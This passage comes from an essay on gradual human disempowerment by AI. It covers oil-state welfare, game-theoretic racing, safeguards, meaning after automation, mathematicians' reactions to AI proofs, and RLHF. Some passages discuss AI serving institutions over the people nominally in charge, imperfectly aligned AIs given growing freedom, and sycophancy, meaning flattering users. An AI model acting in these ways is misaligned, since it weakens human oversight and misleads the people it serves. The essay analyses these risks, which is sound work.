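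Competition between states is supposed to make this neglect hard to avoid, since a state that spent its AI revenue on a basic income could fall behind one that didn't. A rough calculation suggests that how far it falls behind depends on how generous it is. Suppose an automated economy grows by 30% a year if it reinvests everything, and that growth falls in proportion to the share of output spent on people. A state that spends 1% of output on bare subsistence grows by 29.7% a year, and after ten years it is about 2% smaller than a rival that spends nothing. A state that spends 30% grows by 21% a year and ends up about half its rival's size.

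Competition therefore gives states a strong reason to cut generous services but only a weak reason to let people starve. This supports predictions of relative disempowerment, or a decline to meagre support, more than predictions of mass death.

O'Neill and colleagues blame the economic system as a whole. They argue that developers can hardly align AI with human well-being inside an economy that isn't aligned with it. If the economy's goal is endless growth, they write, developers would be training AI to pursue exponential growth, and could sacrifice humanity to it. They also point to the rebound effect, in which a factory that becomes more efficient produces more instead of using less. AI that made every process cleaner could still increase the total damage to the air and water that people need.

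The claim about training is the weaker part of this argument. Developers train models to complete tasks and satisfy users, and no model gets a reward when national output rises. But investors decide which systems get built, and they may well prefer one that replaces a nurse to one that helps her. In this account, the neglect comes from rules and incentives, so a change of chief executive would not end it. O'Neill and colleagues want to replace the goals of the whole economy, which might.

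### Oil states as a test

Oil revenue is the closest historical example of income that a state can collect without most of its people. People have long worried about such income. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* quotes the economist David Ricardo, who observed in 1817 that Spain and Portugal owned the gold and silver mines yet were among the poorest countries in Europe.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates the case when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is badly wrong for Oman, as *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) shows by comparing it with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both were desperately poor when long-serving autocrats took over in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths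 fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

Two autocrats had the same kind of income, but child survival improved at one of the world's fastest rates under one and at one of the slower rates under the other. So we can't predict how a state will treat its people just from knowing that it doesn't need their labour.

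Eibl and Hertog think fear explains the difference. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power during a leftist uprising in the southern province of Dhofar, and used welfare to win people over. To test this worldwide, Eibl and Hertog used a weighted mix of countries that had not faced a threat to estimate how welfare would have developed in threatened countries without one. They also compared changes over time in threatened and unthreatened countries. They conclude that threats to overthrow the system lead the rulers of oil states to share the money, and they expect small elites to keep it when there are no such threats.

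If Oman, the best example of a generous oil state, shared its wealth because its rulers feared revolt, its history is rather bad news about AI. Drago and Laine argue that a government with AI surveillance could spot nearly every plot, and that cheap armed drones could defeat any uprising, so rulers would have little to fear. They add that a regime that shares its wealth out of fear can always go back to repression. However, Oman's child mortality kept falling for more than thirty years after the army defeated the Dhofar rebels, so habits of government, or a lingering fear of revolt, can evidently outlast the original threat.

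Governments can also cut benefits without provoking an uprising. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) describes research by Jim Krane on Gulf monarchies that cut energy subsidies and raised taxes. Academic theory had held that these rulers depended on subsidies and low taxes to keep their citizens' support. More expensive petrol is much less serious than hunger, but the cuts show that people in these countries don't fully control what they receive.

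Democracies have a better record. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service, long before it found oil. Its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or over $300,000 per person. They cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

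The statistics are not conclusive. Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the political curse may exist only in certain periods, such as after the oil price rise of the 1970s, or in certain places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. International IDEA's *Tackling the Resource Curse* warns that many studies of whether democracies manage resources better have problems of theory and method that make it hard to infer much from them.

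Some of the most shocking examples are poor tests of whether states protect people they don't need. Drago and Laine mention the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, while nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue, and a long history of war would have impoverished the country anyway.

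### Workers without rights and voters without work

History contradicts two predictions of the view that states and markets protect people because they need their labour: that workers whom others depend on will do well, and that people who can't work will do badly.

Being needed seems to protect people only if they are also free to withhold their work. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them with extreme cruelty. After emancipation, planters still needed Black workers, but that didn't protect the workers' political rights. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 by 1904, after a new state constitution.

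Retired people no longer work and are unlikely to revolt, yet they receive some of the largest payments that rich democracies make. They vote, they have children who work, and nearly everyone expects to be old one day. In a fully automated economy, almost everyone would be in their position, so support for such payments could be even broader. But people could defend the payments only by voting, because no workers would be left to strike.

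The treatment of severely disabled people depends even more obviously on values. Many democracies support them for life, even those who never pay tax or threaten anyone. Nazi Germany murdered about 250,000 of them, and its propaganda described them as a burden on the state. A government that needs nobody's labour can neglect people, but its values influence whether it does.

The history of the vote gives the pessimists more support. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century European elites extended the vote to head off revolution, and AI might make revolution a much less credible threat. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 after a campaign of petitions, without facing any revolution, so persuasion can sometimes work even when people have no power to force a change.

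### Whether owners and voters with obedient AI would act

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that losing wages would not take economic power away from humans as a group. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own them. If they do earn wages, competition among copies could drive those wages down to the cost of computing power, and governments could tax the rest at more than 50%. Davidson accepts that most of this income might go to a few people.

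With obedient and truthful AI, the leaders of the main countries and companies could also learn that they were heading for disaster, and only a few dozen people would need to reach an agreement. Davidson compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better over time if neither cheats.

Suppose two AI powers each choose every year whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5. Each values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, so if both hold back forever, each gets a total worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If one breaks this pattern and both race forever afterwards, it gets 5 once and then 1 a year, worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 in total, so neither has a reason to race first.

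But suppose cheating also has a probability *p* of producing a permanent lead that is worth 5 every year:

value of cheating = 5 + 9 × (1 + 4p) = 14 + 36p

This exceeds 30 once *p* is above about 44%. Davidson's optimism is therefore reasonable if AI powers stay roughly equal, but much less reasonable if a short head start could decide the contest permanently.

Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues' argument also doubt that people with formal power would keep real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in tax rates. An AI that works for a ministry or a company might similarly serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. A critic replied that English kings knew they were losing power. Parliament's army defeated Charles I and had him beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered this.

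A stronger reply is that people who live entirely on dividends would survive only as long as a government with little need for them kept enforcing their property rights. If they lost their shares, they could not earn a living, as a worker who loses their savings still can. Today's pensioners already face this risk, but in countries where most other people still work.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side, and found it more convincing than he expected. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. People gain an advantage over one another by giving AIs more freedom, and adopt beliefs that excuse it. They come to think that an AI's pointless projects are as good a use of resources as any, and they choose assistants that play down the danger. Prudent investors keep some control but become a shrinking minority.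 The AIs don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned with their users either, so the scenario doesn't show that perfectly obedient AI would lead to the same result.

### Resistance

In many of these scenarios, surprisingly few people get angry. Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this criticism of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that the scenarios leave out important social mechanisms, though he doesn't deny that people could lose power gradually. The scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down, so they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

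Jedlička gives examples of people who fought back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier protesters were. Countries will also differ, since the European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, while China's Communist Party can control how companies use AI. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could alone provoke a reaction strong enough to change its course, which he calls a social singularity.

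This is a serious gap in the scenarios, but the examples also show the limits of resistance. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, and the looms stayed in use. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. Kulveit and colleagues assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain any revolution, and Jedlička grants that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

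Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers one mechanism of the kind Jedlička asks for. According to the summary in the forum post on preconditions, governments delegate to AI because humans are slower, officials then lose the skills they no longer practise, and resisting becomes harder each time. For example, a ministry would struggle to stop using an AI that writes its budgets if none of its staff could write one.

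Davidson thinks people can deal with a gradual danger as it appears, using better knowledge and tools than they have now. This is reassuring only if they remain as able to act as they are today. If Sahoo and Kulveit and colleagues are right, people lose leverage as the evidence accumulates, so waiting for conclusive evidence could leave them with too little leverage to act on it.

### Safeguards

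This is why the token-tax paper recommends taxing the use of AI models before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could pay for some of the redistribution schemes in the previous section. But governments could later repeal it, so early legislation helps only if it is hard to undo.

Alaska shows how difficult it is to guarantee people a payment from the state. It has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the dividend must compete with other spending each year. Alaskans couldn't count on the full amount even though they could vote and work. A constitutional right to a payment would be harder to cut, as long as courts remained independent.

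Drago and Laine put more weight on keeping people useful and power widely spread. They favour better institutions, protection against catastrophes, and technology that helps people stay economically relevant. They are wary of relying on AI to help everyone coordinate, because they expect it to replace workers before it can do that. Keeping people economically relevant would preserve the incentive to protect them, but it becomes very difficult if machines can do everything better and more cheaply.

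Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting how much influence AI accumulates, and strengthening people's control over institutions. O'Neill and colleagues would treat AI as a commons, cap resource use, and favour AI tools that increase people's autonomy, rather than AI agents. A cap on land and energy use would be especially useful in the scenario where solar panels replace farms, because it would protect food supplies directly, even if people had little money.

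Control over armed machines deserves at least as much attention as taxes. If one office commands every police drone, courts and voters may be unable to enforce any other safeguard. Governments now need soldiers, which helps protect people. Requiring several independent bodies to approve the use of force, and keeping human officers who can refuse an order, would preserve some of that protection.

### Early signs

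Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. If revenue in rich countries began to look like that of oil states, they would take it as evidence that the intelligence curse had begun. They also expect companies to stop hiring junior staff before laying anyone off, because ending recruitment attracts less attention.

| Sign | Worrying change | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of government revenue from company taxes | A lasting rise, while taxes on wages shrink | 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022, compared with about 30% from oil in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia |
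| Entry-level jobs | Companies stop recruiting juniors, then cut more senior posts | Mixed evidence on starting wages in the most exposed American jobs in mid-2026 |
| Political freedom | Faster decline where states rely most on AI revenue | 2024 was the 19th year in a row of decline worldwide, a trend that began long before today's AI |
| Legal powers of AI systems | AI systems gain votes, property or real authority in government | No country lets an AI vote, though Albania's prime minister gave one the title of minister in 2025 |
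| Support for people who pay little tax | Pensions and clinics get worse while national income rises | American Social Security reserves may run out in 2033, mainly because the population is ageing |

The first of these signs is unreliable by itself. Congo gets about a third of its state revenue from mining, close to the share Norway gets from oil, yet living conditions in the two countries are very different. Company taxes can also rise for ordinary reasons, such as a good year for profits.

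*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests also looking at teams of humans and AI assistants, which people will probably compete with before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win business while their decisions drift away from what people alone would have valued, human influence could decline even though humans still hold the jobs, and a hiring survey would not show the decline.

The most direct measure is probably the share of national income spent on people who can't repay it, because it would distinguish a country like Oman from one like Equatorial Guinea. But that share may not fall until people have already lost much of their influence. Laws that let machines own land, or that replace police officers with drones, could come earlier, while voters still had a realistic chance of reversing them.

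## Judging whether people would still find meaning once machines do the work

Suppose governments keep paying people, so that everyone has food, a home and an income that no politician can cut, and the AI systems that run the economy treat people well. People could still lose something they need, because some of the things that make a life worthwhile are things they have to do themselves.

### Goods an AI can't supply by doing the task

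A village doctor might find meaning in her job because her patients need her, she does difficult work well, and she decides how to do it. An AI that treated the same patients better and for free would be wonderful for them, but it couldn't give the doctor any of those three things.

Patients don't need a doctor if they would recover just as well without her, however fond of her they are. Personal relationships partly avoid this problem. A child wants his own father at the school play, and even a robot that applauded at the right moments would not be a substitute.

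The philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently produces some result. The mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin makes a similar point in Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, where he compares solving a problem to climbing Everest, which is very different from being airdropped on the summit. People still climb mountains even though aircraft exist. Likewise, people could still do hard things for their own satisfaction if AI did the work, though they could no longer achieve something useful that nothing else could have produced.

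As advice improves, people give up more by deciding for themselves. Suppose a patient would choose the best treatment 80% of the time and an AI would choose it 99% of the time. Choosing for herself lowers her chance of getting the best treatment by 19 percentage points, and most people would sensibly let the AI decide. Choosing whom to marry is different, because part of what makes the choice right is that she made it herself.

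Perry (2023) argues in *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* that building a benevolent AI at all means handing over decisions that belong to people. One of Perry's examples is a driver frustrated at being stuck behind an overly cautious automated car that won't turn right on red. Perry would prefer AI that helps people notice choices they had missed, such as a chatbot that gives a man no advice but asks about his bad moods until he sees a pattern in them. A benevolent AI could presumably work this way, so the objection applies to only one sort of benevolence. Asking questions without giving advice would also be cruel to someone who needs urgent help, such as a person with a burst appendix.

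### Danaher and Bostrom on life after work

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of work. He argues that most jobs are bad for the people who do them, since employers control much of their lives, pay is very unequal and work spills over into free time. But he worries that machines could also take over curing diseases and making discoveries, leaving people with little effect on the things that matter most.

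Danaher considers two responses. People could merge with technology to remain capable enough to contribute, which is close to what he favoured in a 2017 article, *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* In the book he prefers a "virtual utopia", where people give up trying to be useful and devote themselves to games in a very broad sense. He draws on Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, use clubs to get the ball into the hole when they could carry it there. Danaher thinks such a life has room for skill, friendship and virtues such as courage, even though very little depends on who wins.

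Suits himself was less sure. He imagined a man called William Seeker who wants to be a scientist in a world where computers already hold all the answers. Seeker can still investigate, just as people can solve a crossword without looking at the answers. But Suits suspected that some people would decide their lives were worth nothing if they realised that everything they did was a game.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a more extreme situation. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the jobs, from deep redundancy, in which the effort people make in their free time becomes unnecessary too. Under shallow redundancy, a woman still has to run to stay fit and study to learn Spanish, but under deep redundancy a pill keeps her fit and a machine puts the Spanish into her brain, though she can still run if she enjoys it.

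Bostrom thinks five kinds of value could survive even once machines do the work: pleasure, richness of experience, activities done for their own sake, artificial purposes such as those in games, and purposes that come from culture and relationships. The last kind is the hardest for a machine to take over. For example, a man who has promised his grandmother to keep cooking the family's New Year meal himself can't fulfill that promise by having a robot cook it.

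Danaher and Bostrom largely agree about games, but Bostrom also allows that pleasure and experience could make a life extremely good with rather little purpose. If so, meaning may not be a fundamental need, because something else could replace it without serious harm. This would be difficult to check, because an AI that treated aimlessness with a drug would also remove the hopelessness that could reveal it. Doyal and Gough's standard could still be applied, since people too contented to form aims and act on them would have lost their autonomy, however they felt.

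### The view that meaning never depended on being useful

Children, monks and pensioners produce little that anyone buys, yet few people think their lives are meaningless. Many workers also doubt that their jobs are worth doing. In a 2015 YouGov poll, 37% of British workers said their jobs made no meaningful contribution to the world. But Soffia, Wood and Burchell found in *Alienation Is Not "Bullshit"* (2022) that only about 5% of European workers in 2015 said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work. A job can be useful to somebody without contributing much to the world, so both figures may be right. The second suggests that nearly all workers get some sense of usefulness from their jobs, which they could lose if machines did the work.

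People often cite chess as an activity that survived machines. Computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, and people play as much as ever. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* lists chess and Go among many skills that machines overtook, along with the mental arithmetic of "human calculators", whom employers used to value highly. Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to a computer in 2016, retired three years later and gave AI as a reason. Amateurs who play for fun lost very little, but Lee had wanted to be the best, and computers had made that impossible.

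In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a future with very little work, and looked at the idle rich of his day to see how people would cope. He thought most of those with an independent income but no ties or duties had failed disastrously. This was only an impression of his own social world, but it suggests that people need others to have some claim on their time, though not necessarily through a job.

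### What losing a job does to people

The classic study comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that went there in the winter of 1931 and published *Marienthal* in 1933. About three quarters of the village's 478 families had nobody in regular work. The team kept files on families, collected diaries of how people spent their days, and timed villagers walking down the main street. The men dawdled, but the women, who still had households to run, did not. People had far more time to read, and the library had stopped charging, yet they borrowed only about half as many books as before. The team classed 16 of the 100 families it studied closely as unbroken, 48 as resigned, 11 as in despair and 25 as apathetic.

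Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay. It divides up the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a status, and requires them to be active. She thought that people need these things and that few other institutions supply them all.

But Marienthal was also desperately poor, and hunger could explain much of the apathy. The unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per adult, after adjusting for children, while the apathetic families had 19.

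Later research confirms that unemployment harms people but does not settle why. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at a single point in time and 87 that followed them over time. On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs. The gap was wider in countries with unequal incomes or weak unemployment benefits, as one would expect if poverty were part of the cause.

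Stigma also seems to be part of why unemployment makes people unhappy. Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, used a British survey that follows the same people from year to year and found that unemployment hurt people less when many others around them were also out of work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, followed Germans who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their daily lives changed little, since they had no job before or after, but they became considerably more satisfied with life. The most likely explanation is that nobody expects pensioners to work. If nobody expected anyone to work, much of the misery of unemployment might disappear.

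Retirement is probably the closest thing to a life without work that researchers can observe on a large scale. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) studied 8,113 older Americans, using the ages at which people qualify for state pensions to separate the effect of retiring from existing differences between people who retire and people who don't. Retirement increased people's sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked. This is strong evidence against the idea that purpose requires a job, but weaker evidence about a society without jobs, because retired people can look back on decades of work, unlike a 25-year-old who has never worked.

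If jobs do provide something that people would miss, a few hours of work a week may be enough to supply it. Kamerāde and colleagues (2019), in *A shorter working week for everyone*, used British survey data on about 85,000 people, most of whom were surveyed more than once. When people without work took a job of up to eight hours a week, their risk of mental health problems fell by about 30% on average, and longer hours brought no clear further benefit. One day a week might supply enough of Jahoda's five things, or people might benefit from being able to say that they have a job. The study can't separate these explanations.

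### Money without work

Cash trials raise people's income without giving them anything to do. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. The $1,000 group worked a little over an hour less a week than the $50 group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. A companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?*, reported that the $1,000 group's stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement then faded. In Finland, the government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years without conditions. Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group, but only about a third of recipients answered the survey.

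None of these people permanently stopped needing to work, so the trials are weak evidence about life after work. They do suggest that money makes people less anxious but doesn't by itself give them much to do.

A trial in Bangladesh addresses the question more directly. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, divided 745 Rohingya refugees into a group that received a weekly payment, a group that received the same amount for doing a simple job, and a control group. The job improved people's well-being substantially more than the cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay. Poverty can't explain the difference, since both groups received the same money. The stigma of unemployment is also a poor explanation, because hardly anyone in the camps had a job. But refugees in a camp can't travel, study or join a club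 as people in a rich automated society could, and almost any regular activity might have helped them as much.

### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Ryan and Deci's self-determination theory holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness, whatever the source. In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures* (2015), Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues tested the theory with 1,051 students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Students who had more of the three reported greater well-being, even those who said they didn't particularly want them. We would expect this if the three are needs rather than preferences. But the evidence is correlational, and cheerful people may simply notice more freedom and friendship in their lives.

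Games can supply autonomy, competence and relatedness, which is encouraging for Danaher. In *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (2006), Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski reported four studies, including a survey of 730 online players, in which people enjoyed games more when the games better satisfied these needs.

Being useful may add something that games lack. Martela and Ryan (2016) had 76 people play a simple computer game, and told half of them that their play was earning small donations for people in need. Those players felt better afterwards, though they never met the people they helped. If machines already provided for everyone in need, people could no longer help in this way. They could still be useful to one another as friends, so the loss may be partial. The experiment also lasted only a few minutes, so it can't show how people would feel about that loss after twenty years.

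### Mathematics after September 2026

In autumn 2026, mathematicians were in something like William Seeker's position. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Three days later Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A hard problem trains students and produces new ideas, which people then discuss and simplify for years until they fit in a textbook. The medallists fear that if AI delivers answers faster than anyone can absorb them, nobody will do that work and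 mathematicians will stop passing ideas on to one another.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more papers, with over 370 full or partial proofs of open problems. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) collects the reactions. Duminil-Copin cried so hard that he woke his daughter. Matt Zaremsky, who had spent four years on one conjecture, compared his group to people slowly excavating a dinosaur when a company dynamites the site and hands them the bones. Tasmin Chu, at the start of her career, grieved for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her problem, which OpenAI's answer could not replace.

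Three mathematics students at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics, and 9% said more likely, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey*. Aaj Tak's Hindi report, *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*, adds that 76.5% felt less motivated to struggle with hard problems and 59% doubted that mathematics would still be a meaningful career for them in ten years. The survey was an online form that closed just after the October release, according to VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề*, so upset people may be overrepresented and the timing may have made the answers more negative. About three quarters also expected permanent university posts to become harder to get. Fear of losing income could explain some of the low morale, and that fear would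 not exist in a society that supported everybody, but it is harder to attribute the fall in motivation to money.

Several mathematicians reject the medallists' account of what was lost. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees there is a crisis but says that many mathematicians, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. If so, the declaration understates the loss, because an AI can explain a proof to such people, but they won't have found it themselves. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), compares the prestige of hard proofs to the old skill of finding longitude, which he says nobody mourns now that phones do it, though few people ever found longitude for pleasure. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something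 Else*, doubts that the profession looked after its students and ideas very well before AI.

There is also some evidence that people can enjoy and learn from a problem that somebody else has already solved. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with a case that Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in sequences of numbers, and he understood the topic much better when he was later taught it. He didn't know about Euler's proof, though, and a child with a chatbot might soon ask it for the answer. In July, more than 20 mathematicians spoke to Understanding AI for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Even those who thought AI might surpass them at everything said that this wouldn't change why people might want to do mathematics.

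Judged by harm, nobody needed to solve a particular conjecture, since other aims can usually take its place. This argument is least convincing for someone like Alain Valette, who told Proofs and Prompts that the questions behind 46 years of work were gone. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, writes that understanding the world is part of what makes life meaningful, and AI has not taken that away from anyone willing to study its proofs. The distress itself is the clearest candidate for serious harm. Noahpinion quotes Kirwin Hampshire, a student who described a "profound spiritual crisis" and mentioned suicide. If distress like that lasts, it is serious harm, whatever one thinks of the reason for it. The reports were made within weeks of the events, too soon to know who will adapt.

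OpenAI did not intend to hurt mathematicians, and its models did what it asked. It could have been more considerate by consulting them first or withholding some solutions. But Anthropic and Google were working on the same kind of problem, so one company's restraint might only have delayed the news. VietNamNet reports that after the protests, OpenAI and Anthropic promised $15 million for a fund to support mathematicians. The fund could pay for research posts, but it can't give mathematicians back the chance to solve those problems themselves.

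### The closure of decomp.dev

Decompiling a video game means working backwards from the finished program to source code that reproduces it exactly. This used to take volunteers years, and they did it because they loved the games and wanted to know how the games worked. In 2024 Luke Street set up decomp.dev, a website that showed how much of each game people had decompiled. In GamesRadar's *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*, Street says that watching the number rise kept people going when every fraction of a percent took real effort.

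By October 2026, AI could do much of the work. Street objected to what some strangers did, not to the use of AI itself. They copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them and contributed little or nothing back, or they rushed out barely working versions of the games while the volunteers were still working on them. The progress bars had become a "hollow numbers game", Street wrote in a statement quoted by VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing*, and policing hundreds of projects was too much for one hobbyist. Street closed the public index and stopped accepting new projects, but existing projects kept their pages. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* notes that decompilation itself continues faster than ever.

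The volunteers lost a source of motivation and some of their trust in one another, while people who only wanted to play old games on new computers benefited. The volunteers could still meet their needs for competence and company by taking up another hobby, or by carrying on with this one privately among friends. Yet the case is a useful test for Danaher and Bostrom, because AI spoiled part of a hobby that was already very close to what they expect to give people meaning once machines do the work. It was voluntary, difficult and sociable, hardly anyone depended on the result, and nobody relied on it for income.

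Chess escaped this because players agree on what counts as cheating, and a website can ban anyone who uses a computer. Volunteers who publish their project's code can't stop a stranger from finishing it, and anyone, including a company, can work on an unsolved problem in mathematics. So people who spent their lives on games would need good games and protection from other people's AI. A kind AI could provide some of this protection, perhaps by declining to finish a project against its volunteers' wishes, unless somebody badly needed the result. People can get over losing one pastime, but they would be much worse off if AI spoiled each new one about as quickly as they took it up.

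## Checking whether present AI systems serve needs or only wants

The volunteers on decomp.dev lost out because of how other people used AI. On the wants reading of the claim, the harm comes from a person's own AI, which gives them what they like but leaves a need unmet. Researchers can test this on existing systems, which more than a billion people use each month, according to *Positive Alignment*.

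Evidence that an AI system serves wants but not needs has to show both that people like it and that it leaves them worse off in their health, relationships or ability to run their own lives. A harmful system that people dislike doesn't serve their wants either. Researchers also have to compare similar people, because lonely people may use chatbots more often than others.

### How training on approval works

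Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on examples of good answers, and then usually on people's judgements. The best-known method for the last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

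Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the assumption that most of these methods make about how people choose. For two answers, A and B, a simple version is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here P(A) is the chance that a rater picks A, and d is how much better A is than B for the rater. If the answers are equally good, d is 0 and P(A) is one half.

Suppose a 15-year-old asks for help with ten algebra problems. Answer A solves all ten, while answer B solves one and gives hints for the rest. If 70% of raters pick A, then d, the log-odds that a rater prefers A, is about 0.85. Training then pushes the model towards answers like A for every pupil who makes this kind of request, including those who would have preferred hints.

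Suppose that pupils who get hints score 70% in an exam three weeks later, and pupils who get full solutions score 55%. The raters never see the exam, so the 15-point loss doesn't affect the reward model. A million more ratings would only measure the 0.85 more precisely. Developers could ask raters which answer would teach the pupil more, but the raters would have to guess.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how people's ratings of an AI changed over repeated conversations. They adjusted a language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship with the user. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points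 more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead was only 4 points, because people had tired of the friendlier versions and warmed to the colder ones. A company that collected ratings only from first conversations would miss this change. If both trends continued in a straight line, the lead would vanish after about six weeks.

### Aligning to a task, to preferences or to a person's good

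A man furious with his boss tells his AI assistant to write a resignation letter and send it tonight. An assistant aligned only to the task of writing produces a good letter. One aligned to his current preferences also sends it. One aligned to what is good for him might consider that he has two children and no savings, and ask whether he would like to wait until morning.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as a target for narrow tasks where people can easily weigh the trade-offs, such as time against comfort when planning a trip. They also give maths homework as an example. Preferences work there if raters only have to weigh correctness against length, but whether the pupil should get the solutions at all depends on what happens after the conversation.

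Some researchers argue that preferences are a poor target for a general assistant that helps someone for years, because preferences depend on values and circumstances, and both change. When preferences change through learning, an assistant could aim for what the person would want if they were better informed, much as Russell proposes. But preferences can also adapt to poverty or to an addictive product, and then the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. An AI that aims to satisfy someone's current wants may even change those wants for the worse.

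Li (2026) adds in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that choices are an unreliable guide even to what people want. In a study of two decision-making experiments, about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align a general assistant to an ideal of what a good assistant does. Such an assistant admits that it doesn't know exactly what someone wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know the answer. It also recognises that a person's values can take priority over their immediate request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the details of this ideal for society to settle.

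They also point out that present systems don't serve only wants, since companies often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful rather than whether they enjoyed it. But raters can judge harm only from what they are shown, and a chatbot that slowly replaces someone's friends may never give an answer that looks harmful.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It is a useful test of whether AI systems serve only wants, because people enjoy agreement but need accurate information to run their lives.

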